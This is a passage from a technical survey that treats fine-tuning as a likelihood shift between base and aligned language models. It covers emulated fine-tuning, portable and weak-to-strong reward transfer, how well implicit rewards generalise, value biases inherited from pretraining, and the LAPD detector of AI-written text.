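Other ways of combining the stages did better than running them in sequence. *SRFT* applies SFT and reinforcement learning together, weighting them by the model's entropy. This averaged 59.1% on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also uses the example solutions in the reinforcement-learning part of the loss, so timing is not the only difference. Fernando and colleagues alternate between SFT and DPO steps, either at random or according to which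 objective needs more work. They report win rates up to 31% higher than with sequential training on their preference dataset, with little extra computation.

A combined run like this produces no SFT model between the base model and the aligned one. The likelihood shift is still well defined, but without that checkpoint we can't split it into an instruction term and a preference term.

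## Does the likelihood shift work as a reward?

The algebra lets us call any fine-tuned model's log-ratio to its base model a reward, however the model was trained. But we normally also expect a reward to remain useful when a different model writes the answers, and to rank answers that weren't used in training. Researchers have tested transfer by adding one model's log-ratio to another model's log-probabilities, and ranking by comparing log-ratios with ordinary reward models.

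### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, wanted to know what would happen if a model combined the pretraining of a large model with the fine-tuning of a small one. They computed the predictions of such a model from three existing ones:

log π(token) = log π(token, large base) + [log π(token, small tuned) − log π(token, small base)] − log Z

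The bracketed term is the small model's likelihood shift for the next token, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This method is called emulated fine-tuning and requires no training.

Their illustration is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The numbers below are invented.

| Continuation | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned/base ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
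| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| A wrong city | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The small tuned model assigns more probability to places, which is the kind of answer the user wants, but it can't pick out the right city. The large base model can give the right city but is just as likely to give a year. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios produces the right answer.

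Applying the formula to whole answers would require summing over every possible answer, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token instead. This is an approximation when the two base models differ. Suppose an answer can open with A or B, and the small base model chooses each half the time. After A, it continues well only one time in ten. Fine-tuning multiplies the weight of the good A answer by 11 and leaves the other weights alone, which raises its probability from 5% to 37%. A large base model also opens with A half the time, but then continues well half the time. Applying the same reward to its whole answers would give the good answer a probability of 79%. Adding the small model's log-ratios to the large model token by token gives only 61%, because the log-ratio for opening with A reflects how often the small base model continues badly after A.

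Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. Each combination answered 256 prompts from a dialogue dataset and 256 from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user would be to be satisfied. Adding the small model's shift to the large base model produced nearly 70% of the large tuned model's improvement in factuality over the small tuned model, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. Adding the large model's shift to the small base model mostly improved helpfulness.

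GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them.

These results fit the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining and helpful behaviour from fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that the log-ratio is a reward, because the same sum can be grouped differently:

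log π(small tuned) + [log π(large base) − log π(small base)]

Now the bracket measures the effect of pretraining a larger model, which is not a human preference, yet it transfers to the small tuned model just as well. Transfer therefore shows that log-ratios from different models roughly add up. Rewards must have this property, but other quantities can have it too.

In another experiment, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one copy of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A weighted average of the two models' log-ratios gave a smooth trade-off between the goals without further training. Adding that average to the 70-billion-parameter base model improved the trade-off. Two rewards should combine this way, although both log-ratios came from training on the same preference dataset.

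### A reward that can move to a new base model

Emulated fine-tuning has to run three models for every token. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, reduced this to two by training the reward directly. They freeze the base model and train a second network that gives every possible next token a score r. The model's prediction is

π(token) = π0(token) exp(r(token)) / Z

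and training lowers the ordinary SFT loss of this combined prediction. Afterwards, a developer can replace π0 with another pretrained model that has the same vocabulary.

For an example token, lowering the loss means raising

r(example) − log [average of exp(r), over tokens drawn from π0]

By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the example's reward minus the average reward of the base model's outputs. Chijiwa and colleagues compare this with training a reward model on chosen and rejected answers, where the base model's text serves as the rejected answer.

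There is also a proven bound on how much the combined model can change when its base model changes. If the divergence of the old base model from the new one is at most ε, and the largest value of exp(r) is at most a fixed multiple of its average, then the divergence between the two combined models is at most of order √ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore lowers the bound by a factor of about 10.

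But r also contains corrections for the old base model's tendencies. In the three-response example, the old base model gives a probability of 0.70 to another question, 0.20 to the plain answer and 0.10 to the well-organised answer, while the SFT data have 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. If training fits the data exactly, exp(r) is proportional to 0.14, 1.5 and 6. On the more clearly phrased prompt, the base probabilities were already 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. If we treat these as a new base model's probabilities and apply the same r, they become 0.005, 0.33 and 0.66. The question is now about 20 times rarer than in the data, because r corrects a fault that the new base model doesn't have. The same problem affects emulated fine-tuning.

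In practice the transfer still worked. Chijiwa and colleagues trained rewards on Tulu v2, a large set of instructions and answers, then moved them to larger or newer models in the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. The method's accuracy on school mathematics and instruction-following was comparable to emulated fine-tuning's, and it used less memory and computation. Base Llama 3 8B answered one mathematics problem with only the number 18, which was wrong. With a reward trained on Llama 3.2 1B, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 21.

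Adding a penalty that made the reward more even across tokens also made the reward less accurate when used alone to choose tokens, but the combined model did not generally get worse and sometimes improved. A reward can therefore correct a base model well even if it chooses tokens poorly on its own.

### Strengthening or weakening one stage

If the preference term is a reward divided by β, a developer should be able to change β after training. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, use the formula

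π(y | x) is proportional to π1(y | x) × [π2(y | x) / π1(y | x)]^λ

This is the SFT model when λ is 0 and the aligned model when λ is 1. If preference optimisation reached its optimum, λ = 2 gives exactly the model that training with half the original β would have produced. An approximate version adds λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the SFT model's logits at each token.

This requires the SFT model. With only the base and aligned models, one can replace π1 with π0, but then λ multiplies both V and R/β. The table shows both versions for the three-response example, with probabilities in the order question, plain answer, well-organised answer.

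| λ | Scaling the preference stage | Scaling the whole shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100, 0.600, 0.300 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.059, 0.354, 0.587 | 0.223, 0.292, 0.485 |
| 1 | 0.025, 0.150, 0.825 | 0.025, 0.150, 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.003, 0.016, 0.981 | 0.0001, 0.016, 0.984 |

The model replies with another question 6% of the time when only the preference stage is halved, and 22% of the time when the whole shift is halved, because that also undoes part of SFT.

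Zhu and colleagues tested the formula on chat models trained with SFT and then DPO. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent. The last column shows results for DeRa, an earlier method that mixes the logits during generation, with λ = 2.

| Model | SFT | DPO | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.8 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
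| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 | 45.5 | 58.0 |

Doubling the preference term helped three of the four models. On AlpacaEval 2, it helped only the two larger ones. But the paper reports identical scores for the two small models on that benchmark, so at least one of those scores may be a mistake.

They also applied the method to reasoning. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the aligned model was DeepScaleR, which was trained further on mathematics problems. For each λ, they trained a single model to imitate the mixture, to avoid running two models. The λ = 1 row is DeepScaleR.

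| λ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00% | 80.23% | none |
| 0.5 | 38.33% | 83.70% | 17% |
| 1 | 37.50% | 85.20% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 41.25% | 85.20% | 37% |
| 2 | 37.50% | 84.98% | 42% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 83.95% | 48% |
| 10 | 29.58% | 81.58% | 51% |

Under an exact tilt, the average reward can never fall as λ grows, because its rate of change is the variance of the reward divided by β. If the log-ratio measured only whether a solution was correct, accuracy should therefore have kept rising or levelled off. Instead, accuracy peaked and then returned to about where it started, while solutions kept getting shorter. This is probably because the log-ratio also rewards brevity, which eventually lowers accuracy. The approximation at each token and the short imitation training could also have caused some of the fall.

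The same kind of scaling can weaken or reverse supervised training. Zhu and colleagues added a trainable copy of the bottom layer to the 7-billion-parameter version of the starting model and used SFT to teach it short solutions. Moving λ from 0 to 1 shifted the model from long to short reasoning. A negative λ, which subtracts the effect of SFT, lengthened its reasoning and raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by nearly 4% over the original model. So the log-ratio from an SFT stage can also act as an adjustable score, as both the two-term and single-reward accounts imply.

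### Training a larger model on a smaller model's shift

Instead of adding a log-ratio at every token, one can train a larger model to reproduce it. In weak-to-strong preference optimisation (WSPO), Zhu and colleagues minimise the average over example answers of

(1 / length) × [γ × larger model's log-ratio − smaller model's log-ratio]²

Here γ is a chosen constant, and setting it to 0.1 makes the target log-ratio ten times as large as the smaller model's. The examples need no preference labels, and even rejected answers worked.

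But the loss omits the normalising constant, which depends on the starting model. In the three-response example, fine-tuning multiplied the probabilities by 0.036, 0.75 and 8.25. Applying the same factors to a larger model that starts from 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 would give probabilities that add up to 2.93, which is impossible. The larger model can match the differences between the log-ratios, but not all the log-ratios. Training on a limited set of answers makes this conflict less obvious but doesn't remove it.

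Even so, the improvements could be much larger than in the smaller model. The scores below are Arena-Hard win rates for Qwen2 models, in per cent.

| Starting models | 1.5B, before and after DPO | 7B, before | 7B, after DPO | 7B, after WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | 0.9, 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Released instruction-tuned models | 2.4, 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

In the first row, a gain of 1.7 points in the small model became a gain of 23.7 in the large one. An even smaller 0.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing from DPO itself, but its log-ratio still raised the large instruction-tuned model's score to 45.0. This suggests that a model can learn a useful direction of change without being able to benefit from it.

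Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain the amplification. The parameter γ may explain part of it. They found that values of γ below 1 worked better in a dialogue experiment, and these values strengthen the transferred shift much as a λ above 1 does. They did not test transfer between different architectures.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the smaller model's log-ratio to write better training data. It scores each candidate token by

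log π(token, small aligned) − (1 − α) × log π(token, small reference)

At α = 1, the aligned model generates text as usual. At α = 0, only the log-ratio counts, so a very rare token could be chosen if its ratio is high. To prevent this, the method excludes any token whose probability under the aligned model is too far below that of the most likely token.

As α fell from 1 to 0, the answers' implicit reward rose steadily. Their score from a separately trained reward model rose sharply until α reached about 0.5, then stayed relatively high. A higher implicit reward therefore went with a much higher score at first, but further increases brought little extra benefit by that independent measure.

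The researchers then trained larger models on these answers. The smaller models had 3 billion parameters. The table averages four scores from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its release | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the small aligned model's ordinary answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| SFT on contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
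| SFT on contrastive answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |
| WSPO | 25.6 | 18.1 |

The two SFT rows are the most useful comparison here because both sets of answers came from the same pair of small models. Using the log-ratio to choose the words added about 12 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. This is better evidence than the benchmark gains from WSPO that a log-ratio can distinguish good answers from worse ones.

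In the last row, both larger models ended up well below where they started, which conflicts with the results that Zhu and colleagues reported for WSPO. This suggests that copying a log-ratio answer by answer is fragile, but it doesn't refute the earlier results, because the experiments used different model pairs and the settings may have suited one method better than the other. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also found larger gains when the two models were closer in size, which a reward that depended only on the answer wouldn't obviously explain.

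### Ranking answers with different wording

Transfer experiments evaluate a log-ratio by the text it helps to produce. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how well it ranks existing answers. The paper compares two kinds of reward model trained from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit reward model computes a score from the language model's hidden state, and the implicit one uses the log-ratio as its score, as in DPO. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, so random guessing gives 0.5.

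In a controlled test, researchers asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, they also tested paraphrases. The table shows results averaged over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
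| Paraphrased | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.00 | 0.019 |

An accuracy near zero is much worse than guessing. The implicit reward model had learned to score agreement above disagreement in the original wording, but it scored disagreement higher in almost every paraphrased pair.

Razin and colleagues ran a more realistic test with six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. Explicit reward models were more accurate on these versions and on the original test answers, which resembled the training answers in content but not in exact wording. Implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which neither kind had been trained on. The pattern was similar when mathematics was the training subject and chat and programming were new, except that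 both kinds were close to perfect on the original test answers. So implicit reward models generalise worse to changes of wording in particular, not to every kind of change.

### Why the words matter

Razin and colleagues explain the weakness by following a single training step, with the hidden states held fixed. Suppose a prompt has four one-token answers, Yes, Sure, No and Never, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A training step on a preference for Yes over No raises the logit of Yes by 1 and lowers that of No by 1. The probability-weighted average change is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the log-probabilities change by approximately +0.6 for Yes, −1.4 for No and −0.4 for both Sure and Never. Although Sure means much the same as Yes, its implicit reward falls by the same amount as Never's.

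An explicit reward model adjusts one vector that it applies to every answer's hidden state. Suppose the hidden states are single numbers: 1 for Yes, 0.9 for Sure, −1 for No and −0.8 for Never. The same comparison then changes the vector in proportion to 1 − (−1) = 2, so the reward of Sure rises by 1.8 and that of Never falls by 1.6. The reward of Sure rises even though Sure was not in the training data, because its hidden state resembles that of Yes.

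They prove a general version for one-token answers. With fixed hidden states, an implicit reward model stays at an accuracy of 0.5 on tokens it never trained on, no matter how long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank those tokens correctly if the hidden states are suitably arranged. In longer answers, raising the likelihood of one token also tends to lower that of other tokens that are likely in similar contexts. A paraphrase of the chosen answer contains many of those tokens, so its reward can fall because it resembles the chosen answer. The weakness still appeared in the experiments, which did not hold hidden states fixed.

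This mechanism is closely related to likelihood displacement, and it supports the training-dynamics account. Both kinds of reward model fitted the original answers perfectly, so the comparisons alone did not determine the paraphrases' scores. The difference came from how each model computes a score.

The two-term formula would still hold if R were defined as whatever reward the log-ratios imply, but R would then include this odd treatment of paraphrases, even though people who prefer agreement in one wording would presumably prefer it in another.

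Razin and colleagues also rejected the explanation that learning to write answers as well as judge them makes an implicit reward model less accurate. Some researchers had suggested this because finding a correct answer is often harder than checking one. The log-ratio measures only relative change, so a model can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct answers start with a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, the model can rank them all above the wrong ones and still almost never write one.

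An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but hard to find. Reward models based on Pythia-1B learned to tell real cycles from false ones. The implicit reward model was slightly more accurate on new networks than the explicit one (0.993 against 0.980), but it did not produce any correct cycles when asked to write one.

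### Reading two base models as a reward

Any two models define an implicit reward, even if neither was trained from the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) computed this reward between Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, two model families that were pretrained separately.

They began with explicit reward models. They gave ten leading ones, all built on Gemma or Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as success and ability, or with communion, such as love and friendship. Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. These differences reversed for 27 questions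 about the worst thing, and were of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations. An earlier comparison used two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the log-probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. The difference therefore existed before either company's fine-tuning.

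To study it as a reward, they had to deal with rare tokens. If Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model will ever write it. A word that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 1.39. Writing p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, they used the weighted score

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The common word now scores 0.35 and the meaningless token about 0.000000003. The score was tested on a Gemma model trained with SFT to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than the alternatives tried.

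For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest in the shift from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.50. A Markdown formatting token scored lowest, at −0.51, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The weighting makes the score more useful for finding visible differences, but the weighted score is no longer the reward in the tilt formula, so tilting Gemma by it would not produce Llama. Summed over all tokens, the weighted score equals half the difference between the two KL divergences, KL(q ‖ p) − KL(p ‖ q), so it describes how much each token contributes to the models' disagreement. The formatting token at the bottom of the list also shows that a log-ratio reflects style as well as values.

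### The base model's own preferences

The likelihood shift subtracts the base model's log-probability, so it contains none of the preferences that a model had before fine-tuning. The aligned model still has them. Rearranging the two-term formula gives

log π2 = log π0 + V + R/β − C

Suppose one base model is three times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and another is three times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom". If fine-tuning applies the same V and R to both models, and these score the two words equally, each model's odds between the two words stay the same. The likelihood shift is then the same for both words within each model, but one aligned model is still more likely to answer "Freedom" and the other "Love".

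With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.22 between the two models would remove the ninefold gap in odds, but only if the rewards countered the base models' preferences. Christian and colleagues found that the reward models they studied instead tended to favour the same kinds of words as the base models underneath them. When they trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, the difference between families was repeatable and surprisingly durable across sources and amounts of preference data. A developer who uses a reward model from the same family as the base model may therefore reinforce the base model's preferences through R.

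This complicates Wu and colleagues' description of R as the part that accounts for "value and preference". Some of the values in an aligned model's answers come from π0, so the likelihood shift doesn't capture them, and some of R may come from the reward model's pretraining rather than from the people who compared the answers.

It also shows the risk of computing a shift with an unmatched base model. Gemma and Llama favour different values, so a researcher could mistake a difference in pretraining for an effect of fine-tuning.

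## What detecting AI-written text shows about the decomposition

Wu and colleagues derived the two-term formula to build a detector of AI-written text. Such a detector computes a text's likelihood shift and treats a high value as a sign that an AI wrote it. It needs no reward model or training and works well on many benchmarks, but a detector based on a different theory of fine-tuning, or on no theory at all, could also work well.

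### Why AI-written text should have a higher shift

In the simplest case, people write like the base model, π0, and the AI text comes from the aligned model, π2. The average shift is positive for AI text and negative for human text, at 1.61 and −2.18 in the three-response example. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test catches more of the text from π2 than a threshold on the log-ratio does at the same rate of false alarms on text from π0.

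This argument uses neither V nor R. It holds for any two distributions, so the detector could succeed whatever fine-tuning had changed.

Real detection is harder because the AI text usually comes from someone else's model. Wu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its chat version to detect text by GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This works only if fine-tuning at different companies favours similar text. AI text often has a negative shift too, which they attribute to alignment concentrating probability on fewer texts, but the detector only needs AI text to score higher than human text.

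Researchers usually measure a detector's performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives 50%.

The detector also has no access to the prompt. Liu and colleagues, whose detector IRM uses only the raw shift, leave the prompt empty, which makes the normalising constant the same for every text. Nobody can judge whether a text follows an instruction without seeing the instruction, so in detection V can reflect only qualities visible in the text itself, such as tone and layout. The missing prompt affects other detectors too. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) found that supplying it raised the AUROC of every detector tested by at least 10 points.

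### How the LAPD score works

A text's likelihood depends on how difficult the text is as well as on who wrote it. Suppose a simple human text has an average log-probability per token of −2.0 under the base model and −2.3 under the aligned model, while a technical AI text has −2.6 and −2.5. Both models assign a higher likelihood to the human text. The shift from the base model to the aligned model is −0.3 for the human text and +0.1 for the AI text, so ranking by the shift correctly places the AI text higher.

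Wu and colleagues refine the shift into a score called LAPD, short for Log-likelihood Alignment Preference Discrepancy. They first compute the shift of each token, given the text before it. Then they multiply it by the token's surprisal under the aligned model and add up the results:

S = sum over tokens of [−log π2(token)] × [log π2(token) − log π0(token)]

Finally, they standardise S. At each position they draw alternative tokens from the base model, keeping the preceding text fixed, and work out the mean and variance of the weighted shift over these alternatives. The means and variances add up over positions, and

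LAPD = (S − total mean) / square root of the total variance

The three-response example shows the effect of each step if we treat the responses as single tokens at one position.

| Token | Shift | Weight | Weighted shift | LAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | −3.33 | 3.69 | −12.29 | −0.65 |
| Plain answer | −0.29 | 1.90 | −0.55 | 1.47 |
| Well-organised answer | 2.11 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 1.64 |

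Wu and colleagues introduce the weight because shifts fluctuate a lot where many continuations are plausible, which can hide the signal. The weight is largest on surprising tokens, although they describe it as weighting by predictability. A token with probability 0.001 under the aligned model gets about 66 times the weight of one with probability 0.9, so by itself the weight amplifies the noisy positions.

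Their other reason is more convincing. Human writers often choose words that are improbable under the aligned model and less improbable under the base model, and the weight makes these negative shifts count for more. In the table, LAPD mostly picks out the question, which the aligned model rarely writes.

The weight also changes what the score measures. The raw shifts of the two answers differ by 2.40, all of it from the preference term. Standardisation alone would reduce the difference to 1.28, and adding the weight reduces it to 0.17, so in this example LAPD nearly removes the preference term.

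Standardising without the weight would also help the two-term account, because subtracting the mean would cancel the normalising constant, which is the same for every possible token at a given position. The constant no longer cancels once each token has its own weight. LAPD is therefore a useful statistic built from the shift, but it isn't an estimate of V + R/β.

### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues compare their scores with Fast-DetectGPT, an earlier detector that standardises a text's log-probability under a single scoring model. They measure the share of human texts that each detector classifies correctly when both miss the same share of AI texts.

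The first theorem shows that the standardised shift does at least as well as Fast-DetectGPT, apart from an error that vanishes as texts get longer. The theorem assumes that the base model gives human and AI text nearly the same average log-probability per token. It also assumes that the aligned model gives AI tokens a higher average log-probability than human tokens, by at least some ε at every position. Finally, it assumes that the aligned model's log-probability varies at least as much over AI text as the shift does.

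Subtracting the base model's log-probability leaves the gap between the two kinds of text unchanged and doesn't increase the spread. Suppose the gap is 0.2 per token, and the standard deviation per token is 2 for the log-probability and 1 for the shift. Over 100 independent tokens, the gap grows to 20 and the standard deviations to 20 and 10. The two kinds of text are then one standard deviation apart by log-probability and two by shift.

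The second theorem says that LAPD does at least as well as the standardised shift. It keeps the assumptions about the aligned model and adds that the shift and the aligned model's log-probability rise and fall together at least as strongly in human text as in AI text. It also requires the average shift to be almost the same for both kinds of text. The largest relative difference it allows is

ε / (2m + √k × n)

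where m is the largest size of the aligned model's log-probability, n is the largest size of the shift, and the variance of the log-probability is at most k times that of the shift.

This is the case where the raw shift barely separates human from AI text, though Wu and colleagues describe it less exactly as the case where the base and aligned models are close. It conflicts with the first theorem, whose assumptions imply that the average shift is higher for AI text by at least about ε per token. If people and AI models choose from the same tokens, the second theorem allows a difference of at most ε × n / (2m + √k × n), which is always less than ε because k must be at least 1. So the two theorems can't both apply to the same long texts and, contrary to the paper's conclusion, they don't together prove that LAPD beats Fast-DetectGPT.

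The proofs also standardise with the mean and variance of the AI author's choices, which a detector doesn't have. The actual LAPD score uses those of the base model's choices instead.

### Results, with different and matching models

The main experiments use four benchmarks, one of them in two versions, which makes five settings of 2,000 texts each. LAPD has an average AUROC of 92.37%, compared with 86.12% for DNA-DetectLLM, the best earlier method, and 85.60% for the raw shift. Wu and colleagues report that LAPD improves on the best earlier methods by 45.82%, measured as the share of the remaining distance to 100% that it closes. The same calculation using their averages gives 45.0%.

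The raw shift, the quantity the two-term formula describes, performed very unevenly across benchmarks. It scored 93.13% and 96.19% on the two versions of DetectRL, a benchmark of realistic texts from several AI models and subject areas. On M4, which also covers several models and subjects, it scored only 70.46%, while plain likelihood scored 77.63%.

In these experiments, the earlier methods used Falcon 7B models while LAPD used Llama 2 7B models, so the choice of model could account for part of the difference. An appendix reports results for the earlier methods rerun with the Llama 2 pair. The table gives average AUROC over the same five settings. Binoculars compares how surprising a text is to one model with how surprising that model's predictions are to another, and Lastde++ examines how token probabilities vary along the text.

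| Method | Falcon 7B pair | Llama 2 7B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 82.26 | 88.78 |
| Lastde++ | 79.18 | 86.55 |
| Binoculars | 84.03 | 89.72 |
| DNA-DetectLLM | 86.12 | 89.13 |
| Raw shift | not given | 85.60 |
| LAPD | not given | 92.37 |

LAPD still leads, but its relative gain over the best alternative falls to about 26%. The raw shift now scores lower than all four earlier methods. The first theorem is about the standardised shift, so this result doesn't contradict it. Wu and colleagues report results for the raw shift, the weighted shift and the full LAPD score, but not for the shift with standardisation alone, so they never test the theorem's direct prediction.

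LAPD's advantage is larger when false positives have to be rare. With thresholds that wrongly flag 0.5% of human texts, LAPD caught 92.27% of the texts by the three recent models, compared with 69.92% for the raw shift and 66.67% for Binoculars. Binoculars again used the Falcon pair for this comparison, though.

### What a base model can detect by itself

The first theorem assumes that average log-probability under the base model doesn't distinguish human from AI text, but a test of LAPD's components suggests that it does. The table gives AUROC on news (XSum), stories (WritingPrompts) and scientific abstracts (arXiv), again for texts by the three recent models.

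| Score | News | Stories | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, base model | 69.57 | 89.23 | 82.07 |
| Log-likelihood, aligned model | 69.96 | 87.31 | 79.24 |
| Raw shift | 96.55 | 92.87 | 97.66 |
| Weighted shift | 96.40 | 95.84 | 98.04 |
| LAPD | 99.42 | 99.78 | 99.28 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 69.57% means the average AI text scores 0.7 standard deviations above the average human text, and 89.23% means it scores 1.8 above. The decomposition's assumption concerns very long texts and next-token choices after the same opening, so these numbers don't strictly refute it. But the base model separated human and AI text about as well as the aligned model did, and slightly better on stories and abstracts.

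The shift works anyway, probably because the two models assign low likelihood to largely the same texts. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes this shared difficulty and leaves a cleaner signal. This requires the two log-likelihoods to be closely correlated, which is possible even if the base model detects AI text quite well.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for aligned models. They averaged AUROC and F1, a measure that balances missed AI texts against false alarms, over all tasks in DetectRL. Plain log-likelihood scored 66.44% with base Llama 3.2 1B and 77.46% with its instruction-tuned version. For Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 65.74% and 72.53%.

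*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector that needs no aligned model. It scores every token twice with the base model Falcon 7B, once given all the preceding text and once given only the preceding token. The log-ratio of the two probabilities measures how much the earlier context helped predict the token. The detector subtracts the gain expected at that position under the model's own predictions, adds up the differences and standardises the total. On three newer benchmarks it averaged 94.80% AUROC, compared with 69.07% for Fast-DetectGPT with the Falcon pair and 58.11% for plain log-likelihood.

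So AI text differs from human text in ways a base model can measure, even where the model's log-likelihood is a poor guide. Tang and colleagues' ratio could also count as an implicit reward, since any two distributions define one, but this "reward" is for using earlier context well and has nothing to do with labellers' preferences. Their main comparison leaves out LAPD and IRM, so it doesn't show whether their detector is better than those two.

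### Detectors without a preference stage

If a detector's aligned model had only SFT, R/β is zero and its shift is V minus a constant. This appears to be true of at least one of the pairs Wu and colleagues tested. The model card for the Technology Innovation Institute's *falcon-7b-instruct* describes fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, nearly all of them chats and instructions, and lists no preference stage. The card for Provectus' *gpt-j-6b-instruct* mentions only instructions generated by Bloom, another language model, which isn't enough to rule out a preference stage. Meta trained both Llama chat models on human preferences after SFT.

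| Detector | Preference stage | News | Stories | Abstracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPD, Falcon 7B | none listed | 87.35 | 93.37 | 86.29 | 89.0 |
| LAPD, GPT-J 6B | none mentioned | 94.62 | 91.56 | 92.75 | 93.0 |
| LAPD, Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 97.09 | 94.26 | 98.78 | 96.7 |
| LAPD, Llama 2 7B | yes | 99.42 | 99.54 | 99.61 | 99.5 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Falcon 7B | none listed | 94.30 | 95.24 | 96.53 | 95.4 |

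An AUROC of 89% without a preference stage means the detector can work from SFT alone. The two pairs with a preference stage did better. R/β may help detection, but the four pairs also differ in base model, SFT data and amount of fine-tuning, any of which could explain the order.

The Falcon results also show how much LAPD depends on the models it uses. With the Falcon pair, it scored lower than Fast-DetectGPT on all three kinds of text, by about six points on average. The test sets may not be identical, because the Llama 2 results in this comparison differ from those in the main experiment by up to a third of a point, but that difference is far too small to explain a six-point gap.

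Falcon's V can still reflect human preferences, even though Falcon had no preference stage. About 95% of its fine-tuning tokens came from Baize, GPT4All and GPTeacher, three collections that consist largely of text by OpenAI's chat models, which had been through preference training. By copying them, Falcon could have learned habits that labellers had rewarded in those models, and the formula would include all of these habits in V.

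Detectors can also recognise text from models that had only SFT. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested its detector on text from an OLMo 7B model without preference training, and AUROC was 94.1% on biomedical text, 98.1% on news and 99.2% on stories. The paper suggests that SFT implicitly teaches human preferences through its example answers, much as the single-reward account holds. But plain log-likelihood reached 88.4%, 96.6% and 98.1% on the same texts, so this model's writing was easy to detect even without a measure of preference.

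Wu and colleagues also computed the raw shift with base and aligned models from different families. The average AUROC fell from 85.60% to between 55.80% and 76.86%. They take this to validate their derivation, but an unmatched pair would do worse under any account of fine-tuning. The aligned model seems to matter more than the match. On one version of DetectRL, Llama 2 Chat with base Falcon scored 92.35%, while Falcon's instruction-tuned model with base Llama 2 scored 45.33%.

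### Reward models as detectors

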